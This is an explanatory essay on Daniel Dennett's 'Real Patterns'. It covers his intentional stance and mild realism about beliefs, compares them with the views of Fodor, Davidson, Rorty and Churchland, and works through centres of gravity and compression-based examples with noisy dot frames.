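# Dennett's real patterns: when a pattern counts as real, and how his mild realism about beliefs compares with Fodor, Davidson, Rorty and Churchland

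## What is in dispute when philosophers ask whether beliefs are real?

Philosophers of mind have long asked whether people really have beliefs and desires, or whether talk of them is just a handy way of dealing with creatures whose heads contain no such things. In *Real Patterns* (1991), the American philosopher Daniel Dennett (1942–2024) answered that beliefs are real in roughly the way that a pattern in a mass of data is real. Someone who spots the pattern can describe the data more briefly and predict what comes next, even if some of the data depart from it. Dennett called this view mild realism. He set it among the views of his contemporaries Jerry Fodor, Donald Davidson, Richard Rorty and Paul Churchland, which range from the claim that beliefs are structures in the brain to the claim that there are no beliefs at all.

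### Predicting a friend

Suppose a friend says on the phone that she will meet the 6.15 train, and at 6.15 she is standing on the platform. Everyone expected this because they assumed that she wanted to meet someone on the train, believed it would arrive at 6.15 and intended to be there, and that people mostly do what they think will get them what they want. Given those assumptions, she was almost certain to turn up, although nobody knew her route, her walking speed or anything about the state of her brain.

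Folk psychology is philosophers' name for this everyday practice of explaining and predicting what people do by their beliefs, desires and intentions. It deals mostly with propositional attitudes, which are mental states whose content can be put in a that-clause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) gives their general form as "S A that P", where S is a person, A an attitude and P a sentence expressing a proposition. People can have different attitudes to the same proposition. The friend believes that the train will arrive at 6.15, the passenger hopes that it will, and a signalman with a broken signal doubts it.

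To believe something in this technical sense is, roughly, to take it to be true, and a person need not be thinking about it at the time. The friend believed all afternoon that she had a head and that the station had not moved since last week, though she probably thought about neither.

Dennett put prediction at the centre of folk psychology. He granted that people also use folk psychology to sympathise with one another, organise their memories and make sense of their emotions, but he thought these uses depend on a power to predict that people exercise mostly without noticing. Without it, he wrote, we would be "baffling ciphers" to one another. R. A. Sharpe had objected, with examples from Proust, that prediction is hardly what matters when a novelist draws attention to possible lives. Dennett agreed about the novels. He replied that people are interesting because they are unpredictable, but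 that their unpredictability is interesting only against a background of routine predictability. His reply seems right, though it makes prediction a precondition of understanding people rather than the point of understanding them. The argument about patterns needs only this weaker claim.

### One chess computer, three ways to predict it

By 1991 Dennett had been working on the logic of such predictions for two decades. In *Intentional Systems* (1971), he distinguished three strategies for predicting a thing's behaviour, which he called stances, and explained all three with a chess-playing computer. A human player who has just moved might want to know how the machine will reply.

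She could take the physical stance, which means finding out the machine's physical state and using the laws of nature to trace the effects of the input energy through the circuits until the reply came out (in 1971, until type struck paper). Dennett called this a "pointless and herculean labor" that would still work in principle. Of the three stances, only the physical stance can predict breakdowns, because knowing chess or programming won't help the player predict what the machine will do when it has flood water in it.

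Or she could take the design stance and work through the program's instructions for the current position, ignoring the machine's materials and assuming that every part works as designed. She can treat the parts as routines that generate strategies and test consequences, or divide them more finely into multipliers and dividers, or into transistors and switches. People take the same stance whenever they trust an alarm clock to ring at the set hour without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery.

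The third option is to take the intentional stance, which means treating the computer as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. She works out the best move given the computer's goals (checkmate, winning pieces), the rules, and the information it has (the position on the board, and perhaps the fact that she cannot see four moves ahead), and predicts that the computer will make that move. She might say that the computer will not take her knight, because it knows that it would lose a rook in the exchange and does not want to.

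Each step up from the physical stance makes prediction easier but adds a way for it to fail. A prediction from the design stance fails if the machine breaks. One from the intentional stance fails then too, and also if the machine works perfectly but the program plays bad chess. The intentional stance also doesn't usually pick out a single move. Dennett estimated that it can usually rule out only about ninety percent of the legal moves in chess, which would leave three in a position with thirty. That is still much better than nothing, and often no other method of prediction is available. According to Dennett, by 1971 the best chess programs had already become too complex for even their designers to predict from the design stance.

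The choice between stances is practical. The same person can, without contradicting herself, take the intentional stance when she plays against the computer, the design stance when she tries to improve it and the physical stance when she repairs it.

The three stances apply to people too. In examples from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, anyone can predict a diver's path to the water from the physical stance, and can predict from the design stance that a jogger's pulse will rise on a hill, because of what hearts are for. For the friend and her train, only the intentional stance is practical. In *True Believers* (1981), Dennett explained how it yields a prediction. We first treat her as rational, then work out which beliefs and desires she ought to have, given her situation, and predict that she will act to further her goals in the light of her beliefs. As a first rule for the beliefs,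 we credit her with all the truths that bear on her interests and that her experience has made available to her.

A false belief calls for an explanation of how the person came to hold it, and that explanation appeals mostly to true beliefs. If she arrives an hour late, perhaps she mistakenly believed that the train was due at 7.15 because she correctly believed that a usually reliable colleague had told her so.

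The philosophers John Haugeland and Bo Dahlbom criticized Dennett's example of a chess computer as a limited agent on which to base a theory of mind. They pointed out that it cannot cheat, tip over the table or lose on purpose to cheer up an old friend. In *Back from the Drawing Board* (1993), Dennett accepted this description but doubted that it mattered much. He had chosen the chess computer because it was not science fiction, and he thought a robot that gathered firewood would have served as well.

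### The choice that Dennett rejected

None of this shows whether the friend really has the beliefs attributed to her in the prediction. Philosophers had three standard views on this.

A realist about beliefs holds that people really have them, and that facts about the person make statements about her beliefs true or false, whether or not anyone finds the statements useful. Dennett's *True Believers* compares attributing a belief, on one common form of realism, to making a diagnosis. On that view, whether someone believes that there is milk in the fridge is like whether she has a particular virus. An observer can make an educated guess from outside, but the fact is internal, and physiologists who knew enough could in principle check it even if she refused to speak.

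An instrumentalist holds that talk of beliefs is a tool for prediction and need not describe anything real. On this view, the tool may be excellent for predicting what a person will do, but it can't be used to settle the further question of which beliefs she really has.

Eliminative materialism is the view that folk psychology is a false theory and that beliefs and desires do not exist. Eliminativists expect science to abandon beliefs as it abandoned phlogiston, the substance once thought to escape from burning things, and the celestial spheres once thought to carry the planets. People could still talk about beliefs in ordinary life, just as they still say that the sun is going down. An eliminativist can say that a friend believes the train is late without thinking that anyone, strictly speaking, has beliefs.

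Instrumentalism and eliminativism can overlap, since a person may hold both that there are no beliefs and that it is useful to talk as if there were. Dennett was concerned with an assumption underlying the whole debate, which he found in most of his colleagues, that beliefs either exist or do not, with no stable position in between. In 1991 he described this as the view that beliefs must be "vindicated along with the viruses or banished along with the banshees".

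Dennett's opposition to this is more modest than the claim that some things half exist, though it is easily mistaken for that claim. He borrowed the "natural ontological attitude" from the philosopher of science Arthur Fine, which here means taking the things recognised by common sense and science at face value and leaving their ultimate metaphysical status alone. One can still ask, within that attitude, whether beliefs are as real as electrons or as real as centres of gravity, and the two answers might not have the same force.

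### Five positions and one point of agreement

Successful prediction needs some order in the world to exploit. If people keep predicting one another by means of beliefs, there must be a pattern somewhere that they are picking up, and Dennett sorted the positions by what each philosopher took that pattern to be. He listed five, from the most to the least realist:

- Jerry Fodor held what Dennett called industrial-strength realism, on which beliefs are real only if they are distinct, causally active structures in the brain, written in a language of thought (an inner system of symbols with its own grammar and meaning).
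- Donald Davidson held a "regular strength" realism, on which beliefs are what a successful interpretation of someone's speech and behaviour attributes to her, and are none the less real because different interpretations can capture them equally well.
- Dennett's own mild realism makes beliefs objective but noisy patterns, which an observer can make out from the intentional stance, with no deeper fact behind them to settle every disagreement between observers.
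- Richard Rorty held a "milder-than-mild irrealism", on which the pattern is only in the eyes of the beholders.
- Paul Churchland held eliminative materialism, and expected neuroscience to supply a better account of human behaviour with no beliefs in it.

The labels are Dennett's, and so is the arrangement, which happens to put him in the middle.

According to Dennett, all five agreed that folk psychology gives highly reliable predictions of what people do. As evidence he cited Fodor and Churchland, the most and least realist of the five about beliefs. Fodor had opened his book *Psychosemantics* (1987) with a chapter on the persistence of the attitudes. Churchland had called folk psychology "a marvelous intellectual achievement" in 1979, and had judged its overall prowess unsurpassed by anything else our theoretical efforts had produced. So Churchland's case for eliminating beliefs does not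 start from any failure to predict everyday behavior.

Rorty may not fully share the agreement that folk psychology works. Later in the same paper, Dennett imagined him replying that its "success" is something its users talk one another into, which would make the agreement much weaker than Dennett had said. The other four do agree, so nobody can establish that beliefs are real just by pointing out that the friend came to the station, because the eliminativist predicted that too. False theories can also predict well. Astronomers who put the earth at the centre of the universe forecast the positions of the planets for centuries. The philosophers still disagree about why folk psychology works and what its success tells us about what exists.

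### What to call Dennett's view

Dennett described his position differently at different times, which is one reason accounts of it disagree. In 1971 he sounded like an instrumentalist. He wrote that doubts about whether a chess computer "really" has beliefs were misplaced, because his definition required only that one can explain and predict its behaviour by ascribing beliefs to it. He held that it made no difference to the calculation whether one called them beliefs, belief-analogues or "Intentional whatnots".

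By the time of his book *Brainstorms* (1978), Dennett had accepted the label of instrumentalist. In *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, an essay from the early 1980s reprinted in his collected papers, Stephen Stich (2011) called him "a self-professed instrumentalist" and quoted him describing beliefs as "idealized fictions" in a calculus for predicting action. Stich also noted that Dennett declared himself, in the same book, an eliminative materialist about beliefs as people ordinarily understand them. This seems to conflict with Dennett's aim of putting belief on a respectable footing. Stich suggested reconciling the two by reading Dennett as replacing the messy everyday concept with a tidier one that preserved the parts worth caring about.

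The emphasis had changed by *True Believers*. There Dennett called belief "a perfectly objective phenomenon", and remarked that this apparently made him a realist. He added that an observer can discern beliefs only by adopting the intentional stance, and can confirm them only by seeing how well the stance succeeds. This apparently also made him an interpretationist, someone who thinks that having a belief depends on how others can best interpret you. He accepted both labels deliberately, because he rejected the supposed need to choose between them. In *The Intentional Stance* (1987) he called his earlier use of the word "instrumentalism" "a tactical error" and maintained that he had been a realist of a sort all along. But "idealized fictions" is a strange phrase for a realist of any sort to use, so it is hard to explain the whole change as a matter of tactics. Still, the core of his view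 stayed the same from 1971 onwards. He held that a system has beliefs because the intentional stance succeeds in predicting its behavior, whatever its internal machinery.

Dennett uses the phrase "mild realism" in *Real Patterns*, but at the end he declines to say whether his view is a sort of instrumentalism or a sort of realism. He thinks the view is "clearer than either of the labels" and leaves the question to anyone who still finds the labels helpful.

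Another name, "soft instrumentalism", comes from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy rather than that paper. The encyclopedia suggests it for the view that beliefs are real, but less robustly so than people ordinarily think, and cites Dennett's 1991 paper as an example. Hard instrumentalism, by contrast, denies that beliefs exist in any sense. The encyclopedia compares beliefs to the equator. No red stripe runs through the Congo, but we still say something true about where a country is when we say it lies on the equator.

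Mild realism and soft instrumentalism are the same middle position, but the names differ in emphasis. The encyclopedia describes equators and beliefs as "in some sense inventions" that capture something useful about sturdier things. In 1991, Dennett instead stressed that a pattern can be in the data whether or not anyone has noticed it, and that beliefs are "quite real enough to call real" as long as we can predict as well as we do by talking about them.

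Dennett said he aimed only to show that an intermediate view of beliefs is "quite possibly right". His reason was that a parallel view is demonstrably right about some simpler cases.

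## In what sense is a centre of gravity real?

Before he wrote about patterns, Dennett made a simpler comparison, between beliefs and centres of gravity. In 1969 he had tried something similar with voices, asking whether an inventory of everything that exists should include them. Centres of gravity make a better test because physicists can say exactly what they are and what they are useful for.

### One point for a whole hammer

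The centre of gravity of an object is the point at which it balances. To find it, one takes the average position of the object's matter, weighted by mass. (Strictly, that average gives the centre of mass, but the two points coincide wherever gravity is uniform, as it very nearly is across anything a person can lift.)

Suppose a very light rod four metres long has a 3 kg ball at one end and a 1 kg ball at the other. Measured from the heavier ball, the average position is

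(3 × 0 + 1 × 4) / (3 + 1) = 1 metre.

A finger under the rod at that point will balance it, because 3 kg at one metre turns the rod one way exactly as hard as 1 kg at three metres turns it the other way. The rod looks no different there from anywhere else. In a ring, the centre of gravity lies in the hole, where there is no material. If someone slides the lighter ball two metres inwards, the rod's centre of gravity shifts by half a metre, although no matter has moved along that stretch of the rod.

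The centre of gravity becomes more useful when things move. A thrown hammer tumbles, and each of its particles follows a complicated looping path. But the forces between the particles come in equal and opposite pairs, so they cancel across the whole hammer, leaving only gravity if we ignore air resistance. The centre of gravity therefore moves along a parabola, as a small ball would. If it leaves the hand rising at 5 metres per second and moving forward at 4, it will be back at its starting height after about one second, some four metres away. A kilogram of steel contains roughly 10²⁵ atoms, but we can make this prediction without knowing where any of them is. We can't tell from it whether the head or the handle will arrive first.

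Centres of gravity also appear in explanations. A bus standing sideways on a slope tips over when the vertical line through its centre of gravity falls outside its wheels. If the wheels are two metres apart and the centre is one metre above the ground, the bus tips when the slope reaches 45 degrees. If luggage on the roof raises the centre to two metres, it tips at about 27 degrees. "It fell over because its centre of gravity was too high" is a good explanation, even though the centre of gravity is not one of the bus's parts.

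### Abstracta and illata

Dennett called centres of gravity abstract objects, a term that philosophers usually introduce by example. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abstract Objects* lists classes, propositions and the letter "A" among the clear cases, and contrasts them with concrete things such as stars, protons and an "A" chalked on a blackboard. It also warns that there may be no single correct way to distinguish abstract objects from concrete ones. Centres of gravity are a slightly odd case, since they have locations and can move, unlike the number seven. Dennett's main point was that people define them in terms of other things.

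In "Three Kinds of Intentional Psychology" (1981), Dennett turned to the German philosopher of science Hans Reichenbach for a more exact vocabulary. In *The Projective Construction of the World on the Concreta Basis*, Reichenbach (1938) started from concreta, the ordinary things we can observe directly, and asked how we get from them to everything else.

He used the word "abstracta" for things that we define in terms of concreta. Any statement about an abstractum can be replaced by a statement about concreta without losing any content. *Are There Mental Entities?* (Peijnenburg 1999) adapts one of his examples. To say that the species of wallabies has its home in Australia is to say that all wallabies descend from ancestors that lived in Australia. Someone who knew all the facts about the wallabies would therefore already know the facts about the species.

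We infer other things, such as atoms and radio waves, from concreta, and we may be wrong about them. Reichenbach called these illata, from the Latin for "inferred". He imagined observers who know some birds only by their shadows. The shadows make it probable that there are birds, but the birds have "an existence of their own", so a statement about the shadows could be true while the matching statement about the birds is false.

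We sometimes need evidence to tell which kind of thing we are dealing with. The physicist Ernst Mach held that the word "atom" only abbreviated relations between visible bodies, which would make atoms abstracta. Ludwig Boltzmann thought atoms existed independently, and pointed out that astronomers likewise infer huge, distant stars from mere specks of light. Reichenbach judged that later experiments showing the tracks of single particles had settled the matter in Boltzmann's favour.

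The rod's centre of gravity is an abstractum. Nobody could find both balls in place but the centre of gravity missing, whereas a doctor can find that a patient with all the symptoms doesn't have the virus. Dennett classed beliefs as abstracta too. On his view, if a woman is predictable in every way as someone who believes there is milk in the fridge, there is nothing further that might turn out to be missing. In these terms, Fodor takes beliefs to be illata, like the virus.

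Dennett thought the everyday concept of belief was less tidy than this. Peijnenburg reports that he described beliefs as "pulled in two directions", towards abstracta and towards illata, and proposed a "divorce" into two new theories. One would deal abstractly with the beliefs and desires of rational agents, and the other would study the machinery inside them. Peijnenburg objects that this discards the most interesting thing about beliefs, their mixed nature. Reichenbach had treated beliefs as abstracta built partly out of illata, namely sensations, which he thought people infer and never observe. Dennett thus borrowed Reichenbach's terms, legitimately, without adopting his theory of mind.

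Two other features of the original distinction are more awkward for Dennett. One is that statements about an abstractum must be exchangeable for statements about concreta. Nobody can exchange "she believes that the train is late" for a statement about what she does, because what she does also depends on her other beliefs and desires. She may go for coffee, telephone her friend, or stay where she is because it's raining. So her beliefs could meet the requirement only as a whole set, together with her desires, and Dennett offered no formula for exchanging even the whole set.

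The other is that, for Reichenbach, the status of abstracta "depends on a convention". In Peijnenburg's examples, people will probably decide to say that a family's furniture exists and that the height of a mountain does not, and they will hesitate over human society. The convention covers only the use of the word "exists". It does not determine where the wallabies' ancestors lived or where the rod balances. Dennett can therefore accept it and still call belief "a perfectly objective phenomenon", provided he has a principled way to say which abstracta deserve to be called real.

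### Attacked from both sides

In 1988 two critics of *The Intentional Stance* rejected the comparison for opposite reasons, and Dennett quoted both of them with some amusement.

Peter Smith thought that centres of gravity were useful fictions. He wrote that the attraction between the Earth and the Moon does not actually involve two point masses, although treating it that way is accurate enough for many calculations. He concluded that comparing beliefs to centres of gravity did not even suit Dennett's purposes. Dennett believed that the intentional stance reveals a real pattern in people's actions that a purely scientific description would miss. This is a much stronger claim than saying that the stance gives a handy approximation to some truth better put in other terms.

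Fred Dretske, on the other hand, called himself "a realist about centers of gravity". He pointed out that the Earth pulls on every part of the Moon, and that the sum of those pulls acts through a point. He added that one should be clear about what a centre of gravity is before deciding whether to believe in it.

Dretske seems to be right about the physics. We can truly say that the Moon has a centre of gravity without falsely saying that it is a point mass. In a uniform field, the hammer's centre of gravity follows its parabola exactly. Smith's other point is harder to answer. A complete list of the hammer's particles fixes its centre of gravity, and anyone can calculate it from that list. It is much less clear how a physicist would calculate someone's beliefs from a complete list of her particles.

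Dennett remarked that an optimist might think the two criticisms cancelled out and his analogy was exactly right, while a pessimist would think he still had some persuading to do. He tried to do that in *Real Patterns*.

### The lost sock centre

Dennett begins his reply by separating two questions people might mean when they ask whether centres of gravity are real. He calls them the metaphysical path and the scientific path.

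The metaphysical path leads to the general question of whether there are any abstract objects. An object's usefulness is irrelevant to that question, which Dennett illustrated with some less dignified examples. One is the centre of population of the United States, which he defined as the point where two lines cross. One line has as many inhabitants to the north as to the south, and the other has as many to the east as to the west. Adding conditions can make the definition as exact as anyone likes. Dennett's conditions count people up to twenty miles in altitude, leave out orbiting astronauts, and locate each inhabitant by the navel. The point moves all day as people take trains and planes.

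"Dennett's lost sock centre" is the centre of the smallest sphere that would enclose all the socks he had ever lost. Like a centre of gravity, it is a well-defined point. If centres of gravity exist merely because someone can define them, so does the lost sock centre, and a philosopher who doubts that any abstract objects exist should doubt both equally.

Hardly anyone would call the lost sock centre as real as a centre of gravity, though, and the scientific path explains why. On this path, centres of gravity are real because they are "(somehow) good abstract objects". They help people to represent real forces clearly, and so they "deserve to be taken seriously, learned about, used". Someone who knows where the hammer's centre of gravity is and how fast it is moving can predict where it will be in half a second, but knowing where the lost sock centre is doesn't help predict where the next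 sock will be lost. A sock lost inside the sphere would leave the centre where it was, while one lost on a foreign holiday might move it a thousand miles.

The centre of population seems to fall in between. Dennett doubted that it had any value in a scientific theory, but he was quite sure that it lay further west than it had ten years earlier, which is true and tells us something about Americans. So the scientific path, unlike the metaphysical one, appears to allow for degrees, which a mild realist needs. Dennett filled in the "somehow" with his criterion for real patterns, by which a pattern counts as real if it makes a shorter description of the data possible.

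Showing that centres of gravity are useful does not by itself show that they are real. Dennett noticed this himself, and described Dretske as taking them to be "useful (and hence?) real". An instrumentalist would ask what calling them real adds to calling them useful.

### Why Dennett left the metaphysics alone

Dennett's answer relies on the natural ontological attitude, which he took from Fine's *The Shaky Game* (1986). In *Piecemeal Realism* (1991), Fine explained the idea using Nancy Cartwright's example of a sick lemon tree. A gardener is told that its leaves are turning yellow because the roots are waterlogged. If she accepts this explanation as a realist, she takes it to be true, whereas if she accepts it as an instrumentalist, she takes it to be reliable, meaning that it will serve her well in whatever she does next. In both cases she digs and expects to find water.

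The difference is clearer when nobody can see the cause, as with a charged particle that leaves a trail of vapour in a cloud chamber. Even then, both sides will rely on the particle when they design their next experiment. Realists argue that the success of science would be a miracle if its theories weren't at least roughly true. Fine replied that this begs the question, because instrumentalists dispute that success is evidence of truth. He thought instrumentalists had no better argument for their own view. He advised people to accept what science accepts, in the ordinary way, and to stop asking what that acceptance amounts to unless the question makes a difference to the science.

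This attitude leaves many questions about existence open. Fine thought, for instance, that a serious physicist in the decade after 1905 could reasonably have waited to see whether molecules existed. The dispute about beliefs also seems to be about whether a particular kind of thing exists. Churchland expects science to abandon beliefs as it abandoned phlogiston, and chemists did not abandon phlogiston because they doubted material substances in general. So Dennett could set the general doubts aside and ask only whether beliefs are "as real as electrons or centers of gravity". (Rorty rejected the whole debate about realism, but Dennett thought this only postponed the question of why folk psychology works.) Within this attitude, "real" distinguishes centres of gravity from bogus items like the lost sock centre in the ordinary way, and Dennett did not need the word to mean more than that.

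Not everyone thinks Fine was entitled to drop the question. In *Arguing for the Natural Ontological Attitude* (1988), Rouse complained that Fine relied on local, case-by-case judgment to show that such judgment is all anyone needs, which is the same kind of circularity Fine had found in the realists' argument. The natural ontological attitude may not even be neutral. According to Malavolta e Silva's *What is the argument for the natural ontological attitude?* (2019), it was widely disregarded after Alan Musgrave characterised it as a form of realism.

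Rouse's complaint applies less to Dennett than to Fine, since Dennett only needed to set the metaphysical question aside while he made his argument, not show that it was empty. He also had a fair reason to set it aside. If there are no abstract objects, beliefs face the same problem as numbers, and we have learned nothing specific to minds.

But the answer to the question affects Dennett and his rivals differently. A philosopher who believes in viruses and brain cells but not in abstract objects can go on believing in beliefs if Fodor is right about what they are, but if Dennett is right, she has to say that there are none, however well the intentional stance works. By placing beliefs among the abstracta, Dennett makes their existence depend on the existence of abstract objects, which Fodor does not do. Fodor and Ernest Lepore later pressed Dennett on what exists "strictly speaking". The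 phrase "electrons or centers of gravity" obscures this difference, because electrons are illata and Fodor could agree that beliefs are as real as electrons.

### What a belief may lack

Someone who accepts abstract objects might still doubt that beliefs are much like centres of gravity. A centre of gravity has an exact definition, so it has one correct position. One engineer can find a hammer's centre of gravity by balancing it on an edge, and another by hanging it from two points in turn and seeing where the vertical lines through those points cross. If their answers differ by a centimetre, at least one of them has made a mistake.

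Beliefs have no formula like the one for calculating a hammer's centre of gravity. They may also lack a single correct description, unlike the hammer's centre of gravity, since on Dennett's view no deeper fact would settle every disagreement between observers.

The centre of population is a closer parallel, at least before anyone has settled on a definition. Suppose three people live along a road, at 0, 1 and 8 kilometres from its start. Dennett's method, which puts as many people on one side as on the other, places their centre at 1 kilometre. Their average position is 3 kilometres. Neither is the real centre, and which one to use depends on the purpose.

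There is a physical reason to define the centre of gravity as the average position of the mass. If someone throws the rod with the two balls, the average position follows a parabola, whereas the point that divides the mass as evenly as possible is the 3 kg ball, which swings around as the rod tumbles. The comparison with beliefs would hold fully only if there were always a similar reason to prefer one interpretation of a person over all others, and Dennett did not think there always was.

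The hammer's centre of gravity also follows its parabola every time, while people only usually do what their beliefs and desires would lead us to expect. The friend who meant to be on the platform at 6.15 sometimes falls asleep on the sofa instead. A better comparison would have to allow exceptions, which patterns in data can have.

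## When does a pattern count as real on Dennett's criterion?

Dennett used printed dots rather than people to show that a pattern with exceptions can still be real. Nobody disputes where the dots are, and anyone can count the exceptions.

### Six frames of dots

Dennett had a computer program print six rectangles of dots, which he called frames and labelled A to F. Each has 900 dots, in ten rows of ninety. The basic pattern in every row is ten black dots, then ten white, then ten black and so on, so a clean frame would show five black bars with white gaps between them. He called this pattern bar code and took it to be "a real pattern if anything is".

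The program also switched some dots to the wrong colour in all six frames. In the version of the paper reprinted in Bedau and Humphreys's anthology *Emergence* (2008), the proportion of noise in frames A to F is 25, 10, 25, 1, 33 and 50 per cent. Frame D has only about nine dots out of place and looks almost perfect. The bars are still visible in frame E, where a third of the dots are wrong, but not in frame F.

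Dennett resisted saying that frame F contains an indiscernible bar code pattern, even though the same program made all six frames with only the noise setting changed. He thought that "indiscernible pattern" sounds self-contradictory for a good reason. When a dot has a 50 per cent chance of being switched, its final colour doesn't depend on its original colour. A portrait of Napoleon with 50 per cent noise would have looked just like frame F, so frame F contains bar code no more than it contains Napoleon. Knowing how someone produced the data therefore doesn't settle which patterns are in them.

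### Randomness and the shortest description

According to Dennett, whether a pattern is real depends on how briefly someone could describe the data. Suppose a woman wants to send one of the frames to a friend as a string of bits, or binary digits. She could send a bit map, which gives the colour of each dot in turn and takes 900 bits for any frame, patterned or not. But if the frame were a clean bar code, she could use far fewer bits by sending instructions for printing it.

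The mathematician Gregory Chaitin had used this difference to define randomness. On his definition, a series is random if the shortest program that makes a computer print it has about as many bits as the series itself. Suñé and Martínez, in *Real patterns and indispensability*, compare two strings of a million digits. One repeats 01 throughout, so a computer can print it from an instruction like "print '01' half a million times". The other records a million tosses of a fair coin, and no program much shorter than the string can print it.

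The length of the shortest program that outputs a string is called its Kolmogorov complexity, after the Russian mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov, one of those who arrived at the idea independently. The definition assumes a fixed programming language, because the shortest program may be longer in one language than in another. This has led to some argument about how objective the measure is.

Dennett starts from Chaitin's definition of randomness, on which a series is random if nobody could describe it more briefly than by listing it. He infers that a series that isn't random must have a pattern. On his criterion, a pattern is real if some description of the data takes fewer bits than the bit map, "whether or not anyone can concoct it".

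Dennett's criterion is slightly more generous than Chaitin's definition. Chaitin counted a series as random if its shortest program was *about* as long as the series, so saving one or two bits would not stop it from being random, whereas for Dennett any improvement was the mark of a real pattern. The difference matters only in borderline cases, such as frame E.

The criterion excludes a lot, because even a clever person can't find a short description of everything. There are 2⁹⁰⁰ possible frames of 900 dots, but fewer than 2⁸⁹⁰ strings shorter than 890 bits, and each string can describe at most one frame. So fewer than one frame in a thousand has a description that saves more than ten bits. Nearly all possible frames look like television static and have no pattern worth mentioning.

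Giving each frame a name would not save bits overall, and Dennett dealt with this trick in a footnote. The woman could send the letter F, which takes far fewer than 900 bits, but her friend could use it only if she already had a list of what the names stand for. A general system would need a name for every possible frame. Naming 2⁹⁰⁰ frames takes names of up to 900 bits, so on average they save nothing over the bit map. If the list covers only these six frames, the names can be very short, but someone has to send the list first, and it contains all six bit maps.

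### How much bar code saves

Dennett suggested describing a frame by stating the rule for bar code and then listing the dots that break it. For frame D, he wrote, this would take far fewer than 900 bits, and the other frames would need longer descriptions in proportion to their exceptions. He gave no figures, but they are easy to reconstruct, and they show that the method works less well than he implied.

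Picking out one dot from 900 takes about ten bits, because ten binary digits can distinguish 1,024 positions. Frame D has about nine exceptions, so listing them takes about 90 bits. Frame B has 90, so listing them takes 900 bits, as many as the bit map. For frames A and C, the list would be two and a half times as long as the bit map. If listing exceptions were the only way to describe these frames, bar code would not be a real pattern in some frames where anyone can see it at a glance.

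Fortunately there are better codes. A list of positions is wasteful, partly because it puts the exceptions in some particular order, which the friend doesn't need to know. Nine exceptions can come in 362,880 different orders, and choosing one of them wastes about 18 bits. An efficient code also gives short codes to common events and long codes to rare ones. If a proportion p of the dots are exceptions, then each exception ideally costs −log₂ p bits, and each dot that follows the rule costs −log₂(1 − p). The average cost per dot is

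H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p),

which information theorists call the entropy of the noise. In frame B, an exception costs 3.32 bits and an ordinary dot only 0.15. The 90 exceptions therefore take about 299 bits and the 810 ordinary dots about 123, for a total of 422, less than half the length of the bit map.

| Frame | Noise | Exceptions | Bits to list them by position | Bits in an efficient code |
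|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 1% | 9 | 90 | 73 |
| B | 10% | 90 | 900 | 422 |
| A and C | 25% | 225 | 2,250 | 730 |
| E | 33% | 297 | 2,970 | 823 |
| F | 50% | 450 | 4,500 | 900 |

The last column fits Dennett's remark that describing frame F as bar code would be no better than the bit map, and on average "trivially longer". The exceptions alone take 900 bits to encode, and the rule adds to that. His own method of listing exceptions does not fit the remark, because it would make the description five times as long as the bit map.

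The descriptions of the other frames must include the rule too. Dennett's wording, "ten rows of ninety: ten black followed by ten white", has 51 characters, which would take 408 bits at the eight bits a character of ordinary computer text. Bar code would then still save many bits in frame D and 70 in frame B, but none in A, C or E. However, two people who had already agreed on a format for striped patterns would need only the length of a row, the width of a bar, the starting colour and the number of exceptions. These take about 22 bits, which leaves a saving of 55 even in frame E.

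So whether bar code counts as real in frame E depends on how one writes down the rule. This is awkward for a criterion of what is real, but it happens mostly because the frames are small. The rule takes the same number of bits however many dots it covers, while the saving grows with every dot. With noise of 33 per cent, each dot saves about 0.085 bits, so even the 408-bit rule would save more than its own length after about 4,800 dots. Dennett described each frame as a window on "an indefinitely larger world of further data", and if the bars continue in that larger world, they are clearly a real pattern there.

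Real compression programs give similar results. *Are patterns real or imagined?*, by Geometry Matters, reproduces a test in which the philosopher Tyler Millhouse compressed six pictures of a checkerboard, each noisier than the last. Each picture took up 65 kilobytes before compression. Afterwards, they took up 1, 19, 30, 46, 58 and 65 kilobytes. The pattern fades gradually as the noise increases, until compression saves no space.

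Gładziejewski (2025), in *Real patterns, the predictive mind, and the cognitive construction of the manifest image*, treats the total length of a description as the length of the model plus the length of whatever else is needed to recover the data. He compares three models of the string 0110111001101110. Repeating 01 eight times takes 2 bits but gets ten digits wrong. Repeating 01101111 twice takes 8 bits and gets two wrong. Copying out the string takes 16 bits and gets none wrong. If each error adds one bit, the totals are 12, 10 and 16, so the second model gives the shortest total description.

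One bit per error is too few, since the receiver also has to know where the errors are, but Gładziejewski offers the example only as a simplification. It also happens to illustrate the last clause of Dennett's criterion, because a description more efficient than all three models was available whether or not anyone had thought of it. The string is exactly 01101110 written twice, which takes 8 bits with no errors.

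### Patterns that nobody sees

This last clause is hard to reconcile with Dennett's remark that a pattern is in the basic case "'by definition' a candidate for pattern recognition". He wrote that this "loose but unbreakable link to observers" made the word attractive to someone in his position, between instrumentalism and industrial-strength realism. Yet the criterion itself doesn't mention observers, so if a shorter description exists, the pattern is real even if nobody will ever find it.

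Dennett tried to connect the two by speaking of patterns that are discernible in principle. What people can discern in practice depends on their eyes, their knowledge and how the data are presented. They notice symmetry about a vertical axis at once, but often miss it if the picture is tilted a few degrees. Expert chess players can look briefly at a position from a real game and remember where all the pieces were, but they do much worse with randomly placed pieces. Novices find both boards equally hard, even though the pattern the experts see in the real position is there for them too.

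Another of Dennett's examples is frame B in hexadecimal notation, which uses one of sixteen symbols (0 to 9 and A to F) for each group of four dots. He thought readers would struggle to tell the result from a random series, which seems to be an overstatement. If black is 1 and white is 0, a clean row begins FFC00FFC00, and noise of 10 per cent changes only about a third of the symbols. F and 0 would still make up over half of the series, compared with an eighth of a random one. But few people would guess from the series that they were looking at five black bars.

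Pseudo-random number generators produce harder cases. A short program of this kind can print a million digits that look just like the results of coin tosses. By the criterion, those digits have a real pattern, because the program is much shorter than they are. But people could stare at the digits for years without recognising the pattern. They could recognise it only in the sense that, if someone gave them the program, they could run it and check that it prints the same digits.

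Frame F may be such a case. Dennett mentioned that his noise was only pseudo-random, and that anyone with a description of his computer's generator could reproduce its digits exactly. A description of frame F could therefore consist of the rule for bar code, the generator and its starting number. If this description fits into fewer than 900 bits, frame F has a real pattern. The figure of 900 bits in the table is for genuinely random noise.

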